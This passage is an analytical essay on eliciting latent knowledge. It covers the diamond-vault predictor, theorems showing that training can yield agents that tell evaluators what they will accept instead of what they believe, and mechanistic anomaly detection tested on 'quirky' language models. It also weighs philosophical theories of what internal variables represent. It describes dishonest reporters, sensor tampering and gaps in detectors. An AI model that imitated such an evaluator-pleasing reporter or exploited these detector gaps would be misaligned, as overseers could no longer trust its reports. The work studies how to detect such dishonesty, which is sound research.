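- **Random subsets of activations.** The hope is that some subsets allow direct translation but not human simulation. If the human simulator needs far fewer activations, nearly every subset that is sufficient for the translator is also sufficient for the simulator.
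- **A compressed state.** A second model compresses the predictor's state so that it can answer many questions but can't reconstruct the footage. The compressor could run the human simulator itself and store only the conclusions.

The objection to compression requires an extra assumption, because the most direct way to find the best encoding would be to enumerate every possible world. The Center expects that, in practice, a compressor would translate directly in some places and imitate a human in others.

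### What the impossibility theorems cover

Each of these counterexamples shows that a particular method can fail. The impossibility results by Friedl and colleagues apply to a much wider class of methods. In their model, an evaluator accepts an answer if it matches the evaluator's own best guess. An agent is robustly capable if its answers earn the highest possible expected score under every condition in a given set.

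Theorem 5.1 concerns evaluator mistakes that the agent can learn to predict. Suppose that under some training condition, given what the agent observes, the answer the evaluator is most likely to accept for some question is not the one most likely to be true. Every robustly capable agent then gives the answer the evaluator is most likely to accept, because the score depends on matching the evaluator and no other answer scores as well. By Richens and Everitt's theorem, such an agent has an accurate model of its environment, so it doesn't believe the answer it gives.

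For example, an overseer might consistently label thefts hidden by a certain software attack as "diamond present". The reporter with the best score would then give the same wrong answer. Mistakes that the agent can't predict from anything it observes are less harmful, and an honest reporter may still get the highest score.

Theorem 5.2 concerns an evaluator who makes mistakes only outside the training conditions. An agent that always gives the answer the evaluator would accept is then as capable in training as an honest one, so a training strategy that doesn't favor one over the other may produce either. The theorem doesn't establish how likely training is to produce the dishonest agent.

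Indifference here means that, for all the developers know, the training algorithm might produce either agent. A rule that continues training until the agent reaches some level of capability isn't indifferent between capable and incapable agents, but it doesn't help with honesty, because an agent that simulates the evaluator reaches the same level.

Theorem 5.1 has the same conditions as Richens and Everitt's result, so it holds for almost all environments in which the best answer depends on how the environment behaves and the answer doesn't change the environment. Theorem 5.2 requires only that the agent that simulates the evaluator exists, and it does even when those conditions don't hold.

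Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and the developers share the same variables, and that every question refers unambiguously to one of those variables. They also give the evaluator an accurate model of the world, an assumption they call overly optimistic. Honesty is therefore not guaranteed even in a setting that leaves out two of the practical difficulties.

Both theorems cover only training that depends on the agent's behaviour. A causal test gives information about how the agent arrives at its answers, so it can score two agents differently even if they always give the same answers in training. Friedl and colleagues suggest that future work explore feedback from interpretability methods.

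But looking inside the agent avoids Theorem 5.2 only if the test also distinguishes the honest agent from the dishonest one. If the coded-message reporter passes Demski's test, training still favors neither agent. The same is true if the only tests are swaps between ordinary inputs, because a reporter that reads O passes them just as well as one that reads D.

### Asking whether the forecast has its usual cause

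Mechanistic anomaly detection, which the Alignment Research Center proposed in 2022, does not require finding a variable for the diamond. Unlike ordinary anomaly detection, which looks for unusual inputs, it looks for inputs that the predictor handles unusually, even if they look normal.

The method starts with recordings in which the diamond appears on camera because it is really there. The predictor's forecasts in these cases have specific regularities. Millions of pixels form the image of a diamond, different cameras show matching views, and the object hardly changes from one moment to the next. The overseer looks for an explanation of how the predictor's weights produce these regularities, then checks whether the same explanation accounts for the forecast on a new input.

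Suppose a robber replaces the diamond with a convincing fake between two frames. The picture normally stays the same because light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms, but here it stays the same because the robber chose a matching object. The Center argues that even a replica correct to the last atom would not fit the normal explanation. That explanation relies on the arrangement being stable under small disturbances, whereas the swap is a large disturbance that happened to leave the arrangement as it was.

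This requires an adequate definition of "explanation", which the Center acknowledged it didn't yet have. It was trying to formalise a kind of heuristic reasoning that can explain a model's behaviour without proving it. It also mentioned causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research that tests explanations by replacing activations with those from other inputs, much as an interchange test does.

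Real training data may contain some undetected tampering, so the explanation may include tampering as one of its parts. In the simplest case, there are N separate reasons why a diamond appears on camera, with probabilities p₁ to p_N. The overseer picks a number ε larger than the share of tampering in the data. A set S of reasons is "plausibly good" if it accounts for nearly all the cases:

sum of p_k over S ≥ (1 − ε) × (p₁ + … + p_N)

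For a new input, the overseer finds the plausibly good set that explains the forecast least well. If even that set explains the forecast, the plan passes.

Suppose nobody tries to steal the diamond in 90 per cent of the recordings, a guard stops a thief in 9.99 per cent, and tampering goes undetected in the remaining 0.01 per cent. Let ε be 0.1 per cent. A plausibly good set can leave out the recordings with tampering but not those with a guard, so the method flags tampering and accepts a plan that uses a guard. If guards appeared in only 0.05 per cent of the recordings, a plausibly good set could leave those out too, and the method would flag a harmless plan that uses a guard.

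The method would also work for a predictor that never computes D during a hidden theft. If the predictor detects tampering, forecasts a diamond and stops, it still produces its forecast in an unusual way. But the method also flags (1, 1), where the camera is false and the diamond is safe, because it detects a departure from the normal mechanism, which is closer to T than to D.

Novel defences cause a more serious problem. If no training recording contains an attempted theft, a new way of stopping a thief is as unusual as tampering. A commenter on the Alignment Research Center's post thought that in the typical important case, we want an AI to do things for unusual reasons. The Center had already argued in the post that a system limited to familiar mechanisms could still be more capable than people, and that for some other uses, flagging unfamiliar situations for human attention may be enough.

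The Center also suggests a remedy that uses a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond. Leaving the diamond alone and defending it both affect the camera and the plate through the same intermediate fact, that the diamond is safe. The Center proposes looking for the point at which the normal causes of the two readings meet. An explanation must account for each reading separately on the new input, and the overseer checks whether any explanation that does this must also account for their agreement. It must for a new defence, because the only route to either reading goes through the safe diamond, but it need not for tampering, which affects each sensor directly.

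The Center considers the problem impossible to fix with a single sensor, because nothing distinguishes the diamond's safety from other events on the path to the sensor. The second sensor helps here for much the same reason that it helps an interchange test, and it has the same limitation. If the predictor has only one variable for "looks and weighs like a diamond", a glass copy affects both sensors through the same variable as the real diamond, so the method would accept the theft just as it accepts a new defence.

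### Detectors on models that answer wrongly on cue

Mallen and Belrose (2023) created a way to test such detectors on language models. They introduced 12 datasets and fine-tuned "quirky" models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. In those cases, simple probes could recover the correct answer from the models' middle layers, even on questions harder than those they were trained on. An anomaly detector scored 0.94 at identifying the untruthful behaviour, on the measure Roger and colleagues used, where guessing gives 0.5.

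In the original data, every normal prompt contained the name "Alice", so a detector could succeed by noticing that the name was missing. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made this harder by using 16 names for each role. They trained the detectors on easy questions with four of the names for Alice's role, then tested them on hard questions with 12 other names for each role. For the detector they used to compare the two versions of the data, the extra names made detection worse or no better on every dataset except modular addition.

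They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. One group of detectors learned only from the trusted examples, as an overseer would have to do to catch the first case of tampering. The other group could also use unlabelled test examples, which included anomalies.

| | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Best average score, trusted examples only | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Best average score, with unlabelled test examples | 0.94 | 0.79 |

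A score of 0.76 means the detector ranks a normal example as more suspicious than an anomalous one in about a quarter of all pairs. The scores are averages, and results varied widely between tasks. On arithmetic, the best detectors were perfect or nearly so for both models. On questions about city populations, the best score was 0.99 for Mistral but only 0.58 for Llama, although Llama had learned to answer differently for the two kinds of name. On some other tasks Llama hadn't learned the difference, so there was little for a detector to find. Johnston and colleagues found no detector that worked across all models and tasks, and consider the techniques potentially useful only where the stakes are low.

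Bob's faulty method sometimes gives the right answer, and the detectors did about as well on those questions as on the ones where Alice and Bob disagree. With Mistral, the best detector trained only on trusted examples scored 0.86 when the answers agreed and 0.84 when they differed. Flagging a correct answer from Bob corresponds to an alarm on (1, 1), because the method is unusual but the answer is correct. The detectors seem to respond to the context or the mechanism rather than to whether the answer is true.

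Most of the detectors measured how far a model's activations were from those on trusted examples. They worked best where Alice and Bob prompts were easy to separate in the activations, but that separation might reflect differences in the prompts as much as a different way of computing the answer. Another group of detectors came closer to a causal test. They estimated how much the model's preference between "yes" and "no" would change if the usual activation of each attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, were removed. These detectors did somewhat worse overall, but they did better than chance in some cases where the activation-based detectors failed. Combining the two kinds of information in a simple way brought no improvement.

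The quirky models in these experiments follow simple faulty rules on cue, while the vault's predictor would have to handle tampering that nobody had built into its training as a separate mode. Johnston and colleagues conclude that finding out whether detection will work in a real application requires a benchmark closer to that application.

The Alignment Research Center had outlined a closer one in 2022, a grid world in which a diamond sits on a pressure plate in front of two cameras. A robot can push rocks around before a robber wakes up and tries to push the diamond off the grid. The predictor forecasts the colours the cameras will see and the weight on the plate, and the task is to tell a diamond that stayed in place from objects that only have the right colour and weight. The Center expects ordinary training on labelled examples to solve this, because the human simulator has little advantage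 in such a simple world. The grid would be useful for interchange tests because the program records where the diamond is, so a tester could score both D and O on every kind of tampering the grid allows.

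## Does a variable's causal role settle what it is about?

Suppose a tester ran every possible interchange test in such a grid world, and one location passed all of them as D. The tester would then know what sets the location's value and what that value changes. That may not settle whether the location is *about* the diamond. Philosophers of mind have argued over this kind of question since the 1980s, mostly using frogs and toads as examples.

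When a frog looks at a fly, light from the fly forms a pattern on the frog's retina, and the pattern triggers a brain state that makes the frog shoot out its tongue. We would normally say the state is about the fly. But the retinal pattern also causes the state, and more directly than the fly does. The distality problem is to explain why the state represents the distant ("distal") object and not a nearer ("proximal") link in the causal chain.

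Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, separates the distality problem from a second dispute, about whether an animal represents its prey as a particular creature, as food, or as a small moving thing. Everyone in that dispute agrees that the animal's internal state is about an object in the world, but they disagree about which property it attributes to the object. Both problems come up in the vault. The distality problem is whether a variable is about the diamond or the picture. If we ask instead whether the variable means "a diamond" or "something that looks and weighs like a diamond", we are in the second dispute, because a glass copy on the pedestal is also an object rather than a picture.

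The simplest theory of content holds that a state means whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the standard objection. If a small fox makes Joan believe that she sees a cat, this theory makes her belief mean "a cat or a small fox", so she is not mistaken. Applied to O, the theory gives the content "the diamond is there or the feed is false", which is the formula D or T, so O would be right even during a hidden theft. Artiga and Sebastián argue in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation* that newer theories that rely on information alone still don't fully solve the problem of error and also put the content at the wrong distance along the causal chain.

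The fly causes the frog's state, but a predictor computes D and O before the events they concern, so those events cannot cause them. The other theories can still apply if we say that a state carries information about whatever it reliably accompanies, which is one of the usual definitions of carrying information.

### Several routes to the same object

Fred Dretske's "Misrepresentation" (1986) discusses marine bacteria that die in the presence of oxygen. Tiny magnets inside them pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into oxygen-free sediment. If a bar magnet held nearby draws them up into oxygen-rich water, where they die, their magnets seem to have misrepresented where the safe water is. But we could also say that the magnets indicate the local direction of magnetic north, and did so correctly. Dretske saw no principled way to choose between these descriptions as long as the organism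 has only one way of detecting the sediment.

He then considered an animal in which either the sight or the sound of a snake triggers a state R. Because each triggers R equally well, R is about neither the visual pattern nor the sound, which leaves the snake as the obvious candidate.

By this standard, a variable that responds only to camera evidence is not clearly about the diamond. There is a stronger case for a variable that takes the value 1 after either a camera image or a scale reading. Dretske also allows both routes to use the same sense, as long as they rely on different signs. A predictor with a single camera could therefore meet the standard if it can infer that the diamond is present either from the footage or from a plan in which a guard puts the diamond back.

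One obvious reply is that R might be about *any of the sensor patterns*, this sight or that sound. In the vault, this amounts to proposing the variable for what all the sensors would show again. Dretske answered that some animals can learn new signs. Garson's example is a kangaroo rat that recognises rattlesnakes by sight and sound, then learns to recognise their smell. Any list of patterns becomes incomplete when the rat learns another, but "a snake" still describes what R responds to.

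An overseer could try something similar by adding an X-ray detector, continuing the training, and checking whether the detector's readings begin to affect the location that the camera and the scale already affect. If they do, no fixed list of the old sensors' patterns describes what the location responds to. But the description "whatever the current sensors show" would also still fit, however many sensors were added, and it doesn't mention the diamond. Garson's defence of Dretske has the same problem. He argues that the rat's mechanism has the function of producing R in response to whatever stimuli the rat comes to associate with it, but this description also mentions only stimuli. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers still disagree about whether learning solves the problem. The appeal to learning doesn't apply to a predictor whose weights are frozen after training.

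### Which connection depends on which

Jerry Fodor's "A Theory of Content" (1990) compares the causes of a state by whether each would still produce it if the others did not. Foxes trigger Joan's cat belief only because they resemble cats. If cats stopped triggering it, foxes would stop too, but if foxes stopped, cats would still trigger it. Fodor calls this asymmetric dependence and argues that it makes cats the subject of the belief, so Joan is wrong when a fox triggers it.

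The result for O depends on which rival we compare with the diamond. If the rival is false footage, O is about the diamond. False footage sets O to 1 because it resembles footage of a real diamond, and someone could prevent all tampering without changing how O responds to real diamonds. O's value during a hidden theft is then an error, even though the forecast was perfect. If the rival is the picture, the dependence is reversed, and O is about the picture. The diamond affects O only through the picture it will produce, so it would have no effect if O didn't respond to pictures. But O would still respond to pictures if the lights went out and the diamond no longer produced one. By the same reasoning, the frog's state is about its retina.

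D does better because it doesn't depend on any single kind of picture. The predictor can set D to 1 because the diamond is in view, or because it was in view before the lights went out and nobody has entered since. Removing one of these connections leaves the others. Someone can again object that D depends on the whole collection of patterns, and then a defender of Fodor's theory needs a reason to exclude the collection, just as a defender of Dretske's does.

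Fodor's conditions are also hard to test with swaps. They concern what a network would do if it no longer responded to diamonds or to pictures, whereas a swap leaves the network's weights unchanged. The closest experiment would be to retrain copies of the predictor with one of the connections removed.

### What training selected the variable for

Teleological theories explain what a state is about in terms of its function. On the usual account, a part's function is what earlier parts of the same type did that led to their selection. A pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin even if damage prevents it, so the theory leaves room for error. Several philosophers who hold such theories allow learning, as well as evolution, to establish functions. Training could therefore count, since it keeps the settings that reduce the predictor's loss.

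In *A Mark of the Mental* (2017), Karen Neander holds that a perceptual state is about whatever the mechanism producing it has the function of responding to. Her main example is a group of cells in the toad's brain that respond to worm-like objects. She accepts that selection favoured responding to the worm *by* responding to patterns of light, so the mechanism has both functions. She concludes that the state is about the worm because the light carries information about the worm and not the reverse.

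This criterion is too permissive for the overseer's purposes because it counts both D and O as being about the diamond. On ordinary recordings, the mechanism behind O matched the coming picture by responding to signs of the diamond, so it plausibly has both functions, and the picture carries information about the diamond. The case for counting O as being about the diamond is weaker if the training data included tampering, because training then also rewarded O for following the picture when the diamond was gone.

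Ruth Millikan's version of the theory focuses more on the systems that use a state. The frog's tongue-darting system has the function of supplying food. In the past it succeeded because food was present when the state occurred, so the state means that food is present. It does not mean that a retinal image or reflected light is present because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, neither feeds a frog.

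The predictor differs from the frog on this point because its training rewards it for matching footage. The later layers that use O succeed when the picture matches O, regardless of what is in the vault, so O is about the picture. The later layers that use D combine it with T. On ordinary recordings they succeed because D matches the diamond's presence, so D is about the diamond. A predictor trained only on footage can therefore have a variable about the diamond, provided that later layers use the variable in this way to produce the forecast.

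*ELK Thought Dump* is more pessimistic about the training target. If we judge a learner only by its predictions, the obvious definition of truth for it is correct prediction of observations. The post calls this definition solipsistic because it excludes truths about external objects. That fairly describes how we score the predictor's output in training, but it doesn't follow that every intermediate variable is about observations. A weather forecaster graded only on barometer readings can still have a variable for a storm.

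Even if a variable is about the diamond, finding it may be of little use to the overseer. D′, for example, is reliable only on ordinary inputs. Training kept it because it followed the diamond, so on Millikan's theory it is about the diamond and malfunctions during a hidden theft. It would have the right content, but the overseer still could not rely on its value.

### A state that stays the same when the picture changes

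Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, bases his answer on perceptual constancy, the ability to keep track of a fixed property while the sensory input varies. A toad's cells respond to an object 1 centimetre high whether its image covers 2 degrees of the visual field or 32. The object is present every time, but no particular retinal image is, so Schulte takes the cells' response to be about the object.

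This gives an intuitive result in the vault. When the lights go out, D stays at 1 and O falls to 0, so only D has constancy. But a variable for "what the camera would show with the lights on" also stays at 1.

Schulte adds two further conditions. The first, which is his answer to the disjunction reply, is that the content is the most natural of the state's normal causes, meaning the least disjunctive one. Garson finds this ad hoc, because it assumes the desired result instead of explaining it, and prefers Dretske's appeal to learning. The second condition is that if several natural causes remain, the content is the most immediate one. For example, if an insect turns red when it eats potassium, and toads evolved to catch red insects because they need potassium, then the toad's state means "a red speck" rather than "a potassium-rich snack". For the same reason, a variable that responds to a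 diamond's look and weight would mean "something that looks and weighs like a diamond". That variable would also be correct about a glass copy with the same look and weight, so it would not help the owner.

In *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, Balthazar raises two objections to the appeal to constancy. The first, which he calls minor, is that an animal may have a constancy mechanism that its ancestors never used because their conditions were so uniform. The same kind of sensory input then accompanied every success, so the state's history gives no more reason to say the state is about the object than to say it is about that input. A predictor trained with one fixed camera under unchanging light is in this position, even if it would work well with a second camera.

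The second objection concerns how constancy works. Balthazar describes a white surface that reflects all the light falling on it, next to a grey one that reflects half. A simple visual system treats the brightest region as white and judges the other by comparison.

| Light falling on white, grey | Light reaching the eye from white, grey | What the system represents |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 6 | 6, 3 | White and grey, correctly |
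| 3, 3 | 3, 1.5 | White and grey, correctly |
| 3, 9 | 3, 4.5 | The grey surface as white |

The system keeps the colours constant in the first two cases because the ratio of the two brightnesses stays at 2 to 1. But being the brightest region is a property of the incoming light, and it is present whenever the system correctly represents a surface as white. The state could therefore be about this pattern in the light rather than about the surface. Balthazar argues that more realistic models of colour constancy also rely on such patterns.

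In a deterministic predictor, every internal variable is a function of the footage and the plan, so some pattern of this kind in the input, however contorted, always accompanies D exactly. Only the naturalness condition can therefore favour the diamond as what D is about. Balthazar doubts that it works for colour, because how a surface absorbs light depends on relations between the energy levels of electrons, which are no simpler than relations between brightnesses. The case for the diamond is stronger, since "the diamond is in the vault" is a much simpler description than a list of millions of pixel patterns. But it isn't obviously simpler than "something in the vault looks like a diamond".

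### Interpretations that come cheap

A trainer without a settled theory of content might rely on the labels and look for an interpretation of the predictor's activations that makes the teacher's answers true. One reason to distrust this method is that, by Gödel's completeness theorem, every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic (the logic of "all", "some" and "not") is true under some interpretation. An interpretation only has to assign something to each word, and a large network has an enormous number of things to assign.

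Suppose the teacher watches a recording of a hidden theft and answers that the diamond is still there. This answer is false if "the diamond is in the vault" stands for D. If the sentence stands for O, this answer and the teacher's answers about ordinary recordings are all true, so training that rewards agreement with the teacher will favour O. The resulting reporter uses the wrong interpretation of the sentence, but it never contradicts the predictor and need not simulate the teacher's reasoning. Requiring the reporter to be honest doesn't help, because its answers are all true under that interpretation.

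Interchange tests constrain interpretations further by requiring them to predict what happens when the tester changes a value. This requirement rules out most arbitrary assignments of words to activations, but Sutter and colleagues proved that it loses this effect if the alignment map can be any reversible function.

Even a perfect match between two causal structures doesn't determine what either one describes. A water tank draining through a narrow pipe and a capacitor discharging through a resistor can follow the same equation, with water level in place of voltage. Someone who found that equation in a network could not tell from it alone whether the network models a tank or a capacitor.

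A name's history, as well as structure, helps determine what it refers to. "Neptune" refers to a particular planet partly because astronomers gave it that name in 1846 and later speakers learned it from earlier ones. Researchers could look for a similar history inside a predictor by saving copies throughout training. They could note when a variable appears and what the network was learning at the time, then follow the variable into later copies. They could also interpret the network while it is small and easier to understand, and use each interpretation as evidence for the next.

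Such a record doesn't distinguish D from O if all the training data is ordinary, because both variables would appear in response to the same recordings. The developers would have to arrange the training so that D and O have different histories. They might begin with forecasts of the scale alone. A variable that appeared at this stage couldn't mean "the camera will show a diamond", though it could mean "something weighs as much as a diamond". Next they could add the camera and see whether it affects the same variable. Finally, they could add obvious tampering and see whether the variable still follows the diamond while a separate one develops for T.

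A variable's function can also change. Penguins' flippers evolved from wings that were used for flight, but they no longer have that function. Some philosophers therefore define function by recent selection only. In a network, a variable that first followed the diamond might come to follow the picture if later training rewards this, and a sudden reorganisation of the network could make the variable impossible to trace. The training history can help the tester decide where to look for D, but the tester still has to check what the variable does now.

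### What a causal abstraction assumes about meaning

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) connects these debates to the formal theory behind interchange tests. It proposes that a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the system, possibly after a reversible redescription of the system's variables. It then uses three criteria from Harding's earlier work to determine when a part of such a system represents something. The part must carry information about the thing, the system must use that information for its task, and the part must be able to misrepresent the thing.

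In their example, a child sees two pairs of pictures and solves the same task as the small network described earlier. The child works out whether each pair matches, then compares the results. An internal state that records whether the two faces in the second pair have the same expression meets all three criteria. It carries the information, the child uses it, and if something set it to the wrong value, the child would give the wrong answer.

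To simplify the discussion, Geiger and colleagues assume that the inputs and outputs already have meanings. A variable's meaning, such as "these two faces have the same expression", then follows from the meanings of the two face inputs. In the vault, the meanings of the inputs and outputs are the point in dispute. If the inputs mean "the footage so far looks like this" and "these are the planned actions", and the output means "the camera will show a diamond", then the meaning of O follows but the meaning of D doesn't, because neither the inputs nor the output is about the diamond itself. To get the meaning of D, someone has to add that the footage is evidence about a room.

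The third criterion raises a related difficulty. Suppose a network nearly matches a simple algorithm but gives a wrong answer for one input. We can say that it follows the simple algorithm and misrepresents that input, or that it follows a slightly different algorithm without error. Geiger and colleagues point out that the second algorithm fits the network's causal structure better. To say that the network misrepresents the input, we need a reason to prefer the first algorithm, such as its simplicity or a tendency of the larger system to correct the mistake.

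An overseer has the same choice about a location that takes the value 1 during a hidden theft. The location might hold D (whether the diamond is there) and be wrong, or hold O (whether the camera will show the diamond) and be right. O is the better reading because it fits the result of every swap. Training on footage will also never correct the supposed mistake, since the forecast was accurate. The overseer gains nothing by insisting that the location is "really" about the diamond.

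Geiger and colleagues also examine a circuit that computes whether the first pair matches and, separately, the final answer, but never directly computes whether the second pair matches. The two computed values determine whether the second pair matches, so under a suitable redescription the circuit implements the same algorithm as the child. But to change the result for the first pair while keeping the result for the second, an experimenter must also replace the rule that computes the final answer. The second pair is then represented by a set of operations that someone could perform on the circuit, rather than by a location in it.

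Geiger and colleagues are willing to call this implementation, because the redescription gives an experimenter full control over the circuit in the algorithm's terms. They take the same view of unrestricted alignment maps, but they hold that some implementations in this sense explain little. People usually want an explanation to predict what a system will do in new situations. If the child has learned a general rule for "same", replacing the faces with arrows should make no difference. Failure with arrows would mean that the state represented sameness only within some limited domain. Geiger and colleagues conclude that understanding representations purely through their causal role is not enough to explain behavior in new situations, and that researchers also need to know how the system learns.

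### Two ways for the evidence to fall short

Two objections to interchange tests are easy to confuse. One is that even if we knew a variable's full causal role, we might still not know what the variable is about. The other is that we don't yet know its full causal role, because the available tests don't establish it.

An example with two vaults isolates the first complaint. One vault holds a diamond and the other a moissanite, a different gem cut to look and weigh the same. The sensors produce identical recordings, and training produces two predictors with identical weights. Most teleological theorists would accept that physical duplicates can differ in what their states are about, so one predictor may have a variable for diamonds and the other a variable for moissanites. No experiment on the networks could reveal this difference, but an overseer can determine which gem a predictor's variable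 is about by finding out which vault its cameras are in.

The confusion between D and O falls under the second complaint. Their causal roles differ, and a hidden theft would reveal the difference, but ordinary recordings contain no hidden thefts. A theory of content cannot make up for the lack of such cases. Even an overseer who fully accepted Millikan's theory would need the same tampered inputs and labels to find out whether the later layers use a location as D or as O.

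The first complaint seems more serious for a variable that tracks what every possible sensor would show. Suppose a thief replaces the diamond with a copy that no instrument could tell from the original. If the predictor has a variable that registers the swap, its causal role differs from that of a variable that registers only appearances. The difficulty is again finding inputs that separate the two and someone who can label those inputs. If nothing in the predictor registers the swap, philosophers can still dispute whether its variable is about the diamond and mistaken, or about appearances and correct. On either view, the overseer would read the same value, which would not reveal the theft.
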